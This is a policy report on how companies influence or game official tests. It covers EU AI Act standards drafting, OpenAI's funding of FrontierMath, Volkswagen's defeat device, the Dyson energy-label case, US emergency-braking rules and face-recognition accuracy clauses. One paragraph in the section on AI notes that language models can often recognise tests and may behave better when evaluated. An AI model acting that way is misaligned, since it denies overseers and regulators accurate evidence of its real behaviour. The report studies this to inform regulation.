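Antitrust law does not restrict much of this power. The Court noted that Hydrolevel's case did not involve a good-faith interpretation with reasonable safety grounds, so a committee that sincerely judges a rival's product dangerous has a much stronger defence. Companies may also still lobby lawmakers and agencies for a test that suits them. Relief is slow, too. Hydrolevel had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value before the trial began, and the Supreme Court ruled eleven years after the letter.

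Antitrust law protects least against tests that are too easy. Both lawsuits came from manufacturers that a standard had kept out of the market. If suppliers agree on a test that all their products pass, no competitor loses sales, so none has a reason to sue. The people harmed are those the software misidentifies, and antitrust law offers them little.

### Who sits on the European committee

JTC 21, a committee of CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the AI Act's harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out that the drafters have to settle technical details and also make discretionary choices about protecting fundamental rights. One such choice is how much less accurate a system may be for one group than for another.

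JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who described themselves as members or whom others described that way, and added a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
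| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 percent. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for US companies, including four for Microsoft and four for IBM. The group saw no reason to think that the self-reporting was biased, but consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have more reason than civil servants to advertise their seats on the committee.

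The count is also incomplete, because the Commission said there were more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, the share from corporations and consultancies could be as low as 39 percent or as high as 68 percent, depending on where the missing 57 people worked.

Official statements conflict as well. The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that industry still made up the majority of participants. A year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, it cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It did not give the response rate. Some of the independents may be consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory grouped with the companies, so the two counts could differ partly because they classify experts differently.

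A headcount also doesn't show who votes. Individual experts try to reach consensus in working groups, but national standards bodies vote on the drafts. A company with offices in several countries can join several of those bodies, and it can hire consultants, who don't have to declare publicly whom they represent. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. On the British national committee, two of 89 members came from civil society.

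Time and money also affect who writes the standards. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a French doctoral thesis, draws on interviews with JTC 21 experts about how they drafted and negotiated. Those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part. This fits the account of an officer on one national committee, who told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. In a group that small, one company that can spare a full-time employee may have more influence than ten members who attend occasionally.

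### What the companies got

These findings show that companies have had many opportunities to influence the standards, but not whether they succeeded. The best-documented attempt had mixed results.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, large US technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO 42001, the existing international management standard, as its standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO 42001 and was also the editor for the quality management standard at JTC 21. ISO 42001 deals with how an organisation runs itself, whereas the AI Act regulates products. It also defines risk as risk to the organisation. One expert said this definition would have let companies balance people's rights against profit.

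The companies did not get what they wanted. The European Commission ruled ISO 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line, departing from it where European law required something different. But the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that delay was the purpose, though the group produced no document proving it.

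In the American cases, a vote count and sworn testimony connected the companies' conduct to the outcome. Nothing similar is public for JTC 21. The committee's code of conduct generally bars participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for, and working documents stay inside the standards bodies. To prove capture, a researcher would need the successive drafts, the comments on each one and the commenters' employers.

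Gornet suggests that the standards might also turn out weak because standards bodies avoid hard choices about values. She argues that they do this by writing in general terms, so their standards repeat ethical principles without saying how to comply. A vague standard suits a company that wants to choose its own test conditions, but the company didn't necessarily cause the vagueness.

The Ombudsman's inquiry ended without a finding of maladministration by the European Commission. Because the inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, its result does not settle who shaped the drafts.

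### Tests that companies write or pay for

Most AI benchmarks never go before a standards committee. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies claim the authority of standards for tests they wrote themselves. People trust a standard because subject experts and representatives of those affected have agreed on it under known procedures. Other industries then evaluate whether a product meets the standard. AI companies often publish an evaluation before anyone has agreed on what would be good enough, and describe it in the language of standards.

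Abdu and Jacobs think that publishing a test of child safety or election misinformation makes a company look like an expert in that subject, even if its expertise is in building models. They think the political question of how much harm to accept also starts to look like a technical one that the company is best placed to answer.

One of Abdu and Jacobs's examples is testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He compared AI with cars and aircraft, said that methods for testing AI were much less mature, and called for more funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as a case for delaying regulation and keeping industry's experts at the centre of it. But Amodei's description of the methods was accurate, and a senator could have concluded that the government should pay for its own tests.

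The essay is persuasive about how companies talk but weaker on consequences, because it does not show that this talk led any law to adopt a company's benchmark. Its judgement that companies' safety claims are "first and foremost" marketing also seems too sweeping. For instance, Anthropic's experiment with the limits of the test machine made every company's coding scores less impressive, including its own.

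#### FrontierMath

A company can also influence a benchmark by paying an outside group to create it. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a mathematics test, in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch disclosed the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced o3's score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written its problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, later wrote that the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.

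In January 2025 Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and there is no public evidence that it did. But a developer can benefit without training on the answers, because it can see which kinds of problem its model fails and choose other training material accordingly, while its competitors have to guess.

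Epoch has since stated OpenAI's funding and access openly. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

Disclosure lets readers discount a score, and the hidden solutions offer a partial check. With only 50 problems, however, the check can detect only a large advantage. A model that can solve 25 percent of such problems would solve 12 or 13 of the 50 on average, but about one time in five it would solve fewer than nine or more than 16 by chance. If a model scored 25 percent on the problems its developer had seen and 18 percent on the hidden ones, nobody could tell from those scores whether the developer had gained from seeing the first set.

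### The case for letting companies take part

Companies know things that outsiders do not, including which inputs make their products fail and which tests other companies could game. The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. A committee without them might write a test that no laboratory could run, a fault found in parts of the 2002 voting-machine standard.

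Consensus rules also offer some protection, because they give a small group with a good objection a chance to hold up a draft. There is no such chance with one company's position paper. In Europe, a public consultation also comes before the vote. Companies often disagree, too. A supplier whose software works well at night has good reason to push for street images in the test, so a committee with many competing firms is safer than one with a few firms that share the same weakness.

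The problem would remain even if the government wrote the test. Official tests also become outdated, as the voting-machine limit did. Agencies hear mostly from companies, and a company that lobbied an agency for the same result would have the immunity that Allied Tube was denied.

### Limiting control of the test

Balanced voting deals with the most obvious abuse. Under the rules of the American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard. Such a limit on the expert panel would not have stopped Allied Tube, because the decisive vote was open to anyone who joined the fire association. A waiting period would have stopped it, and the association now requires 180 days of membership before people can vote. For JTC 21, a limit on votes from one corporate group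 would have to apply across the national committees, because the same employer can appear several times among them.

Public money can help other interests take part in writing standards. The European Commission gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These sums cover all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The funding has had some effect, with ANEC experts in every JTC 21 working group and Small Business Standards leading the group responsible for risk management. But the four organisations cannot vote on the drafts, so their influence depends on persuading the people who vote.

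Disclosure is an easier step. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the public to know who employs JTC 21's experts and who its consultants' clients are. The Commission objects that its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy those rules in full, but a list of employers and clients would exclude nobody. The Commission also says the effect of disclosure on the standards bodies' business model would need study, but that is a better reason to keep selling the finished documents than to conceal who wrote them. The equivalent for a benchmark is a statement, published before the first score, of who funded the benchmark, who owns the questions and who has seen the answers.

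Of these remedies, changing how evaluators are paid has the strongest evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

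The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. AI testing is also different because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, so a public body would have few to choose from. It would also need a legal right of access to the models. Still, the basic arrangement would transfer easily to face recognition, where many laboratories could run a fixed protocol. Suppliers would pay a fee to the regulator, which would choose the laboratory and retest a sample of products.

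A regulator can also reject a bad standard. The Commission reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. Its checklist includes whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. Applied strictly, those two criteria would catch a standard that let a company choose its own test conditions. If a weak standard gets through, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect.

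However, the Commission cannot rewrite the technical content, and rejecting a standard would further delay a project that is already late. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans at that stage for common specifications, the substitute that the AI Act allows, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Companies that need a standard by a certain date will press the Commission to accept whatever it receives. The Commission could refuse more easily if it had already drafted its own test.

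## How car and appliance tests were gamed and repaired

European carmakers knew the official emissions test in every detail, so they could game it without controlling it. Few AI laws have been in force long enough to show how companies respond to a fixed test. Car and appliance makers have faced fixed tests for far longer, and regulators and courts have already tried several repairs.

### What the old laboratory cycle allowed

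European regulators tested new car models on the New European Driving Cycle until a replacement began to phase in during 2017. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes. It covered about 11 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h, with gentle acceleration and a brief top speed of 120 km/h. Because the pattern never changed, laboratories could reproduce one another's results, but engineers could also tune a car specifically for that pattern.

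The procedure left the carmaker many legal choices. The laboratory could be as warm as 30°C, and a warm engine burns less fuel. The battery could start fully charged, and heavy optional equipment did not count. The maker could then declare a carbon dioxide (CO2) figure up to 4 percent below the measured one. The Dutch research institute TNO (2016) also lists air conditioning, which uses fuel on the road but was not part of the test. Small reductions like these compound, so five choices that each cut the reading by 3 percent would lower the official figure by about 14 percent (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86).

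*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared official CO2 figures with fuel records and road tests for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. On average, cars built in 2001 emitted 8 percent more on the road than in the laboratory. By 2017 the gap was 39 percent. The official average for new cars fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre over those years, a drop of 30 percent. Adjusting for the gap gives road emissions of roughly 184 and 165 grams, a drop of only 10 percent.

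Drivers' habits probably don't explain much of the gap's growth. Tietge and colleagues note that the gap grew faster after 2007, shortly before the EU set binding CO2 targets, and that it jumped when carmakers redesigned a model. The 2015 edition of *From Laboratory to Road* estimates that the choices allowed in laboratory testing explained more than half of the gap. About a tenth came from technology such as stop-start systems, which save more fuel in the test than in ordinary driving.

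All of this was possible without breaking the rules. The 2014 edition of *From Laboratory to Road* points out that the test cycle was never meant to measure average fuel consumption, and says the report does not aim to incriminate carmakers. That is fair to the engineers, but governments were still basing CO2 targets and car taxes on the test results.

The replacement laboratory test is longer and more demanding. Automotive World reports that it gives CO2 figures about 21 percent higher than the old cycle for 2018 cars, and that the remaining gap to real driving is 14 percent. Together, these put real-world emissions about 38 percent above the old test's figure (1.21 × 1.14), almost the same gap as before. The new test therefore closed much of the gap by making the official figure more realistic, while the cars used about as much fuel as before. Buyers still gained, since the old gap had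 cost an average driver about €400 a year in unexpected fuel.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Drivers could notice extra fuel use when they filled the tank, but not extra nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. A European Parliament text published by the Greens/EFA group lists the early warnings about these emissions. In 2011 the European Commission's own research centre reported that diesel cars emitted two to four times the NOx limit on average over whole road routes. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, put the figure for newer diesels at about seven times the limit. The Commission did not question how member states were enforcing the law.

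The ICCT also paid for road tests in the United States, where researchers at West Virginia University found two Volkswagen diesels emitting up to 35 times the legal limit of NOx. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and updated the software. California's regulator retested the cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the cause in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

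According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation from the same month, software in the engine computer tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On rollers, a car can travel for miles without anyone turning the wheel. When the readings matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls fully. At other times it switched to a "road calibration" that weakened them, and NOx emissions rose to 10 to 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to a $2.8 billion penalty.

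Software can be tuned to a test's conditions without detecting the test itself. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on other Volkswagen software, which ran one emission control fully only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. The old laboratory test was well within that range, but conditions in Germany and Austria were outside it for much of the year. The Court treated this too as a defeat device, the legal term for equipment that weakens emission controls in normal driving. It held that the need to protect the engine could not justify a device that would operate for most of the year.

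### Testing on the road, with a margin

The EU's main repair was to add a test on public roads. A technician attaches portable instruments to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes through town, countryside and motorway, with at least 16 kilometres of each. The rules set limits on the conditions, including temperatures from −7 to 35°C and altitudes up to 1,300 metres, but no two trips within those limits are the same, so a carmaker can no longer tune the engine to one known pattern of speeds.

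The NOx limit applies to the town section as well as the whole trip. Suppose the limit is 120 milligrams per kilometre, and a car emits 200 milligrams per kilometre for 30 kilometres in town and 60 milligrams per kilometre for the other 60 kilometres. Its average of about 107 would meet the limit, but the car would still fail because it emits too much in town, where most people would breathe the exhaust.

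Road measurements are less precise than laboratory ones, so the Commission multiplied the laboratory limit by a conformity factor:

road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit.

*The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) gives the figures for a diesel car with a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. The road limit was to be 2.1 times that at first (168 milligrams) and then 1.5 times (120 milligrams). Later regulations reduced the factor further.

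| Conformity factor | Road limit for this car | Applied to new car types |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 mg/km | From September 2017 |
| 1.5 | 120 mg/km | Planned for January 2020, but replaced first |
| 1.43 | 114 mg/km | From January 2020 |
| 1.10 | 88 mg/km | From September 2023 |

A diesel that emitted 150 milligrams per kilometre on the road, nearly twice the laboratory limit, would have passed in 2018 and failed in 2020. Even the loosest factor excluded the worst cars, since one that emitted 560 milligrams, seven times the limit, would have failed at every stage. But a margin of 110 percent was far more than imprecise instruments could explain, and it mainly gave the industry time to adapt. A conformity factor also makes the public bear the uncertainty of a test, unlike the confidence bounds discussed earlier, which put it on the company.

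Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court, and in December 2018 the General Court agreed with them. It held that the NOx limit was an essential element of a law passed by the EU legislature, that the limit already applied to real driving, and that the Commission could not loosen it while writing a test procedure. The judges accepted that technical constraints might justify some adjustment, but found this gap so large that the road test could not show whether a car met the actual limit. The court left the factors in force for a further period so that lawmakers could fix the problem.

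The ruling never took effect. According to *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022), the cities had no right to sue because the regulation did not directly concern them. The regulation governed which cars companies could sell and left the cities free to restrict traffic on their own streets. The Court of Justice therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. By then the factor had already fallen to 1.43.

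The EU also made emissions checks compulsory for vehicles already on the road and gave the Commission new enforcement powers, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). *EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain* reports that the auditors welcomed the changes but warned that carmakers might find ways around the new tests. They also thought high costs might limit the kind of independent testing that had exposed Volkswagen.

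### Dyson and the empty vacuum cleaner

From September 2014, every vacuum cleaner sold in the EU needed an energy label, and laboratories measured its efficiency with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, argued that this misled shoppers. Its rivals' bags clog as they fill, so a machine can perform well when empty and much worse after a few weeks of cleaning.

The BBC's *Dyson wins ruling over vacuum cleaner tests* also quotes a more serious allegation by Dyson, that some manufacturers used low motor power "when in the test state" and raised it automatically as the machine filled with dust. If so, the effect on the label would resemble that of Volkswagen's switch. But a sensor that raises the power to keep suction steady could also be a useful feature, and the court did not have to decide whether it was that or a way to game the test. A test with dust in the container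 would have measured the extra electricity in either case.

Dyson initially lost its case because it had failed to show that a more reliable, accurate and reproducible test existed, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Dyson's action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling* (2015). Dust makes results harder to reproduce, and a label is of little use if two laboratories give the same machine different grades.

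The Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017 because the lower court had misread Dyson's argument. Dyson had argued that the Commission had no power to choose this test, not only that the test was poor, because the underlying directive required that shoppers be given information about energy consumption "during use".

According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling* (2018), the judges accepted that argument. They required a method that was as close as possible to actual conditions of use, with the container filled to some level, and that still gave scientifically valid results. They annulled the whole regulation because the label could not work without the method. The misleading EU label for vacuum cleaners disappeared in January 2019, leaving shoppers with none. Dyson later sought damages for lost sales, and the General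 Court refused them in 2021.

The Dyson and emissions judgments of 2018 came five weeks apart and rest on the same principle, that an official who writes a test may not use it to change what the law requires. Dyson had standing to sue because the rule put it at a disadvantage as a manufacturer, but the cities did not, even though their residents breathed the exhaust.

### Automatic emergency braking

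The United States has tried to prevent gaming from the start in its standard for automatic emergency braking, in which a car detects an imminent collision and brakes by itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued the standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can then test cars on sale.

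*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the tests. In all but the last row below, the car must warn the driver and avoid any contact.

| Situation | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead, driver does not brake | Any from 10 to 80 km/h | Daylight |
| Stopped car ahead, driver brakes too gently | Any from 70 to 100 km/h | Daylight |
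| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h, driver does not brake | Any from 40 to 80 km/h | Daylight |
| Car ahead slows down | 50 or 80 km/h, at any distance from 12 to 40 m | Daylight |
| Adult crosses from the right | Any from 10 to 60 km/h | Daylight, and darkness with low and high beams |
| Child steps out from behind parked cars | Any from 10 to 50 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult stands in the car's path | Any from 10 to 55 km/h | Daylight, and darkness with low and high beams |
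| Adult walks along the road ahead | Any from 10 to 65 km/h | Daylight, and darkness with low and high beams |
| Steel plate on the road, or a gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h | Daylight; the car must not brake hard |

"Any" has the opposite effect here from the one it had in the earlier calculations. Under a general provision for these standards, when a requirement covers "any" value in a range, the vehicle must be able to meet it at every value, and the agency picks which values to test, so a carmaker can't comply by showing a good result at 30 km/h alone.

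Suppose a car stops in time for a crossing pedestrian at every whole-number speed from 10 to 60 km/h except 47, 48, 49 and 50. If the maker knew the tests would be at 20, 40 and 60, it could ignore the fault. If NHTSA picks at random from the 51 speeds, each run has a 7.8 percent chance of exposing the fault. The chance rises to 56 percent over ten runs and 91 percent over thirty. Inspectors can still miss the fault, but the car is illegal whether or not they find it, and the maker has a reason to look for it first.

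The standard also prevents some of the choices that weakened the old emissions test. NHTSA may test with cruise control and the collision warning on any available setting, and with the battery at any charge from 5 to 100 percent. If the driver changes the braking system's mode, the system must normally return to a compliant mode the next time the car starts.

The standard still has no tests in rain or fog, on wet roads, or below freezing. The system must work at up to 145 km/h when a car is ahead, but the no-contact tests stop at 100 km/h. The false-alarm tests are much narrower than the others. They use one speed, one size of steel plate and one gap between parked cars, all published in advance, so a maker could tune its cars to pass them even if the cars still braked needlessly for shadows or bridges.

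#### The industry's objections and the proposed delay

Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024. The agency's reply, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in the test with the hidden pedestrian, but denied other requests. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes John Bozzella, head of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, who called NHTSA's response "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety. In January 2025, the group asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the next month, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

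Bozzella's last claim is hard to accept, since NHTSA expected the rule to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. The worry about frustrated drivers is more reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason annoys its driver and may cause a rear-end crash. A no-contact rule that allows no failed runs is also severe. A system that avoids contact 99 percent of the time would have only an 82 percent chance of completing 20 independent runs without a failure.

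On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for most carmakers from September 1, 2029 to September 2031. The proposal would also clarify how far the test speed may vary and add a way to verify that the system detects its own malfunctions. The agency has opened a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 deadline remains in force until it adopts a final rule, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the change has already happened.

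NHTSA says it extended the deadline for its automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule because the technology has progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It points out that carmakers already had more than five years and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of automatic braking.

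Both sides could be right about the facts, because fitting an automatic braking system is much easier than making one that works in the dark. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have now met a voluntary pledge to fit the technology to nearly all their vehicles. The difficulties NHTSA found show that meeting such a pledge is weak evidence of performance. But the proposed delay covers the whole standard, including low-speed daylight tests, which NHTSA did not list among the difficulties.

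### What would work for AI

A regulator could apply much of the braking standard to face recognition. Engineers can measure the size of a face in pixels, the angle of the head, the light and the years between two photographs. The regulator could set a range for each and choose test points within those ranges after the supplier has fixed the version for sale. Checking thousands of images costs far less than running a braking test with a car and a dummy.

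Setting ranges is much harder for a general-purpose model. A car that stops in time at 40 and 60 km/h will probably also do so at 50, so testers can learn something about the speeds in between from a few tests. Requests to a chatbot can't be ordered like speeds. A model may answer a medical question correctly but fail when a patient words it differently, and nobody can list all the uses people will find for it. The nearest equivalent of a road test would be a random sample of real requests, with users' privacy protected. Even that would miss rare and dangerous uses, which need separate tests.

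Test recognition is also a different problem in AI than in cars. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code to detect the test, and investigators could find it. Researchers have found that leading language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model can acquire this ability in training without anyone intending it, and no single line of code contains it. A ban on defeat devices would catch a company that built one deliberately, but it would do little about a model that had learned to behave better when tested.

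Software also changes after approval. A carmaker can update a braking system, but the brakes and most of the sensors stay the same, whereas an AI company can replace the whole model overnight and keep its name. The EU's checks on cars already in circulation are therefore a better guide for AI than approval before sale. A regulator could open an ordinary customer account and repeat the test every month, without telling the company which account it was.

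Results in actual use are harder to collect for AI than for cars. The ICCT could measure the CO2 gap because drivers know how much fuel they buy. A police force often doesn't learn whether the person it was looking for was in the database, so it can't tell from its search records how many matches the software missed. To count them, someone would have to add searches with known answers.

European law may offer one more remedy. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate" accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A company disadvantaged by a test under ideal conditions might argue, as Dyson did, that the test is inconsistent with the law's requirements. The argument would be weaker than Dyson's, because "appropriate" accuracy is a vaguer standard than energy consumption "during use".

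## Drafting worst-case and condition-specific requirements

A legislature that wants to prevent best-case selection can write the requirement in four main ways. It can require a system to meet the pass mark in every listed condition, or only in the condition that matches the intended use. It can set a separate pass mark for each condition. Or it can define a range of conditions and let the regulator choose the test points within it. Suppliers can game each of these in a different way.

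| Design | What it stops | What it costs | How a supplier can still game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every listed condition | Passing on one good result | Bars products that do most tasks well, unless tests are large | Keep hard conditions off the list |
| The condition that matches the use | Testing on portraits and selling for street footage | An official has to match each use to a test | Describe the use narrowly |
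| A pass mark for each condition | A single number that is too easy for portraits and too hard for night footage | Lawmakers have to set and update several numbers | Lobby for a low mark, or leave out the hardest images |
| A range, with test points chosen by the regulator | Tuning a product to a known test | The regulator needs images, staff and money | Narrow the range |

If the photo software in the first example had to reach 95 percent in every listed condition, it would fail only on night-time street footage, where it scores 81 percent. The supplier could then improve the software or persuade the committee to merge night-time and daylight footage into one condition called "camera images". If the software finds 97 percent of people in daylight images and those images make up nine-tenths of the merged set, it scores 95.4 percent and passes.

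A clause that counts only results from conditions matching the intended use avoids failing a product over uses it will never have. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) take this approach, requiring companies that check people's identity online to assess their software in conditions "substantially similar" to actual use, including the devices that customers are likely to have. For police software, the weak point is that the clause depends on how the use is described. A supplier could win approval for identifying people in custody, and a detective could then run a still from a shop's camera through the same program. The clause works only if it also forbids the police from running searches with types of image that the approval doesn't cover.

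The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes signing in without passwords, already sets separate pass marks for different test conditions in its certification programme for face and fingerprint software. Under its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), laboratories separately test products that compare a customer's selfie with a photograph of an identity document and products that compare it with the digital image stored in the document's chip. At the stricter of two levels, the software must wrongly reject fewer than 7 percent of genuine customers when it uses the photographed document and fewer than 5 percent when it uses the chip image.

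Even with a pass mark for each condition, a supplier can improve its score by removing the hardest cases. Suppose the software finds 810 of 1,000 people in night-time footage, and the laboratory lets it skip images it rates as too poor to search. If it skips 175 images, all of which it would have got wrong, its score rises from 81 percent to 810 out of 825, or 98.2 percent. The FIDO rules prevent this by counting a customer as wrongly rejected if the software never captures their face.

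A range, like the one in the American braking standard, makes it risky to tune a product to particular test points. For face recognition, the range might run from 20 to 120 pixels between the eyes. A supplier whose software fails below 40 pixels would argue that the range should start there, and much street footage might then fall outside the test. The FIDO programme has a similar weakness, because the laboratory and the supplier agree on the range of configurations to test, such as different thicknesses of glass over a sensor, before the programme's secretariat approves it.

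### Two proposals for police searches

Item 14 of the Policing Project's *Legislative Checklist for Congress* would allow police agencies to buy only from a supplier that had shown high accuracy in NIST's tests with low-quality search images, across the demographic groups present in actual use. An administrative body would decide what counts as high.

In its separate brief on testing, the Policing Project reports that the best algorithm made seven times as many errors on webcam-quality pictures as on good ones. NIST does not regularly test algorithms on surveillance images, a gap that EPIC, a privacy group, also criticises. The checklist therefore recommends that Congress have NIST add these images, use larger and more representative databases, and test the algorithms that suppliers actually sell to police.

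The Policing Project's *Legislative Checklist for State Lawmakers* does not mention low-quality images. It lists only high accuracy across demographic groups in "NIST testing", so a state that copied it could accept a supplier's mugshot results, much as Virginia did. Both checklists also include testing each system in actual use at least once a year, which could expose such a supplier after the police had bought the software.

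U.S. Congress' *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025) would turn similar ideas into federal law. U.S. Congress records show that Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on July 23, 2025, with four other members. It has three testing requirements:

- Police could use only a system that somebody submits every year to a new NIST benchmark for law enforcement, and a new system would need an independent test first.
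- The system would have to achieve "a sufficiently high level of accuracy" on that benchmark, both overall and in how much its accuracy varies by race, ethnicity, gender and age.
- An independent body would test each system every year as police actually use it, and would also measure how human reviewers affect its accuracy.

The bill describes the benchmark's conditions better than Virginia's law did. NIST would have to use search images of the types and quality that police actually use, and databases as large as theirs. But the bill sets no pass mark, and it is unclear who would set one. One subsection leaves the decision to NIST, while another requires the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division to issue a rule on the same question. Perhaps the department would choose the pass mark and NIST would apply it, but the bill doesn't specify this.

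The phrase "overall accuracy" would also let NIST average the image types, so good mugshot results could offset bad results on camera stills. Police would have to submit the system to the yearly test in actual use, but the bill doesn't require the system to reach any particular result.

### NIST's own error limits

NIST does set pass marks in its Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63-4), which cover online services rather than police work. One volume covers identity proofing, when a new customer first shows who they are, and another covers later sign-ins.

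| Requirement | Identity proofing (SP 800-63A-4) | Signing in (SP 800-63B-4) |
|---|---|---|
| False matches in one-to-one comparisons | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 in every group |
| Missed matches in one-to-one comparisons | At most 1 in 100 | Should be under 5 in 100 |
| False positives in one-to-many searches | At most 1 in 1,000 searches | No limit |
| Differences between groups | No group more than 25 percent worse than the overall rate | No limit beyond the false match rate above |
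| Groups to consider | Sex, age and skin tone | Sex and skin tone |
| Operating threshold | One, fixed for everybody | One, fixed for everybody |

The 25 percent rule defines "minimal" with a number, which Virginia never did. In NIST's example, software that misses 0.6 percent of all genuine matches may miss at most 0.75 percent in any group. But a purely relative limit can reject the better product. A program that misses 0.2 percent of all customers and 0.3 percent of older ones would fail, because its rate for older customers is 50 percent higher than its overall rate. A program that misses 0.9 percent of all customers and 1.1 percent of older ones would pass, even though it turns away more than three times as many older people as the first.

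The sign-in volume avoids that problem for false matches by applying the same absolute limit to every group. But that limit allows large differences between groups, so a program could comply while producing one false match in 10,000 comparisons for one group and one in a million for another.

NIST's rule for one-to-many searches is almost the reverse of Virginia's. It limits false positives but not misses, so a program that never reported a match would meet it. That makes some sense when a company is only looking for duplicate accounts, because a person has to review each result before the company turns a customer away. A rule for police searches needs both limits. NIST's size requirement for the test database is still worth copying. The database must be at least 90 percent as large as the one the company searches or plans to search, so a supplier can't qualify by testing on a small, easy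 one.

### Virginia's clause, redrafted

The Code of Virginia required 98 percent true positives "within one or more datasets relevant to the application" and "minimal performance variations" between groups. Six changes to this wording would close most of its gaps.

1. **Name the task and the images.** The new text should require one-to-many searches, so that one-to-one scores no longer count, and list the types of image that police search. The state should approve software for one type at a time.
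2. **Limit both errors at one threshold.** The supplier should have to find enough of the right people and avoid false matches at the same setting, and police should have to use that setting.
3. **Give group differences a number.** An absolute limit for every group protects people from a bad product, and a ratio catches large gaps below that limit. The ratio should not apply to very low error rates, where it would reject good products.
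4. **Approve a version.** The approval should cover the exact build and its settings. The Virginia Department of General Services approved individual versions in practice, and the statute should require it.
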